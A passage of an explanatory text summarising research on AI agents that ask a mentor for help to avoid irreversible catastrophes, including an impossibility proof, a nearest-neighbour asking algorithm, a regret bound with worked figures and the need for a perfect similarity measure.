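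The paper first proves that asking for help can fail even with a perfectly safe mentor. If the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, any agent that asks on a share of steps that shrinks toward zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions, so that an answer about one gives no information about the others. The agent has to guess in most of them, and the small risks from its wrong guesses add up.

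The results are better if the mentor's policy comes from a class that an ordinary learning algorithm could learn if mistakes were harmless. The agent predicts what the mentor would do, then looks for the most similar past situation in which the mentor chose that action. If that situation is too different from the current one, the agent asks for help. Learning keeps the number of wrong predictions low, and asking in unfamiliar situations limits how dangerous each one can be. As the planned number of steps grows, both the share of steps on which the agent asks for help and its total extra risk compared with the mentor shrink towards zero.

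Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend this to agents that must also earn reward in a world where their actions have lasting effects. Unlike Cohen and Hutter's result about value, this one compares the agent with a mentor who started from the same place, so a robot in the river counts as a failure. Over T steps, both the reward lost relative to the mentor and the number of questions grow at most in proportion to

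T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2))

ignoring logarithms, where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. For a million steps and a constant of 1, this comes to about 32,000 questions if n is 1, 534,000 if n is 10 and 934,000 if n is 100. With a realistic description of a town, the bound would allow the robot to ask at almost every step.

The algorithm doesn't use rewards, so its guarantee holds for whatever reward function the owner intended, including one that protects the lawn. If the mentor always drives around the grass, hundreds of logged rewards for crossing it have no effect on what the robot does. But without rewards, the robot also has no evidence that any route is better than the mentor's, so it isn't guaranteed to do better than the mentor.

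The agent must also measure perfectly how similar two situations are. The robot whose camera mislabelled wet concrete wouldn't ask for help. Plaut and colleagues compare this requirement to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built. They suggest that an initial offline dataset could greatly reduce the number of questions, because the agent would no longer have to learn everything by asking its mentor.
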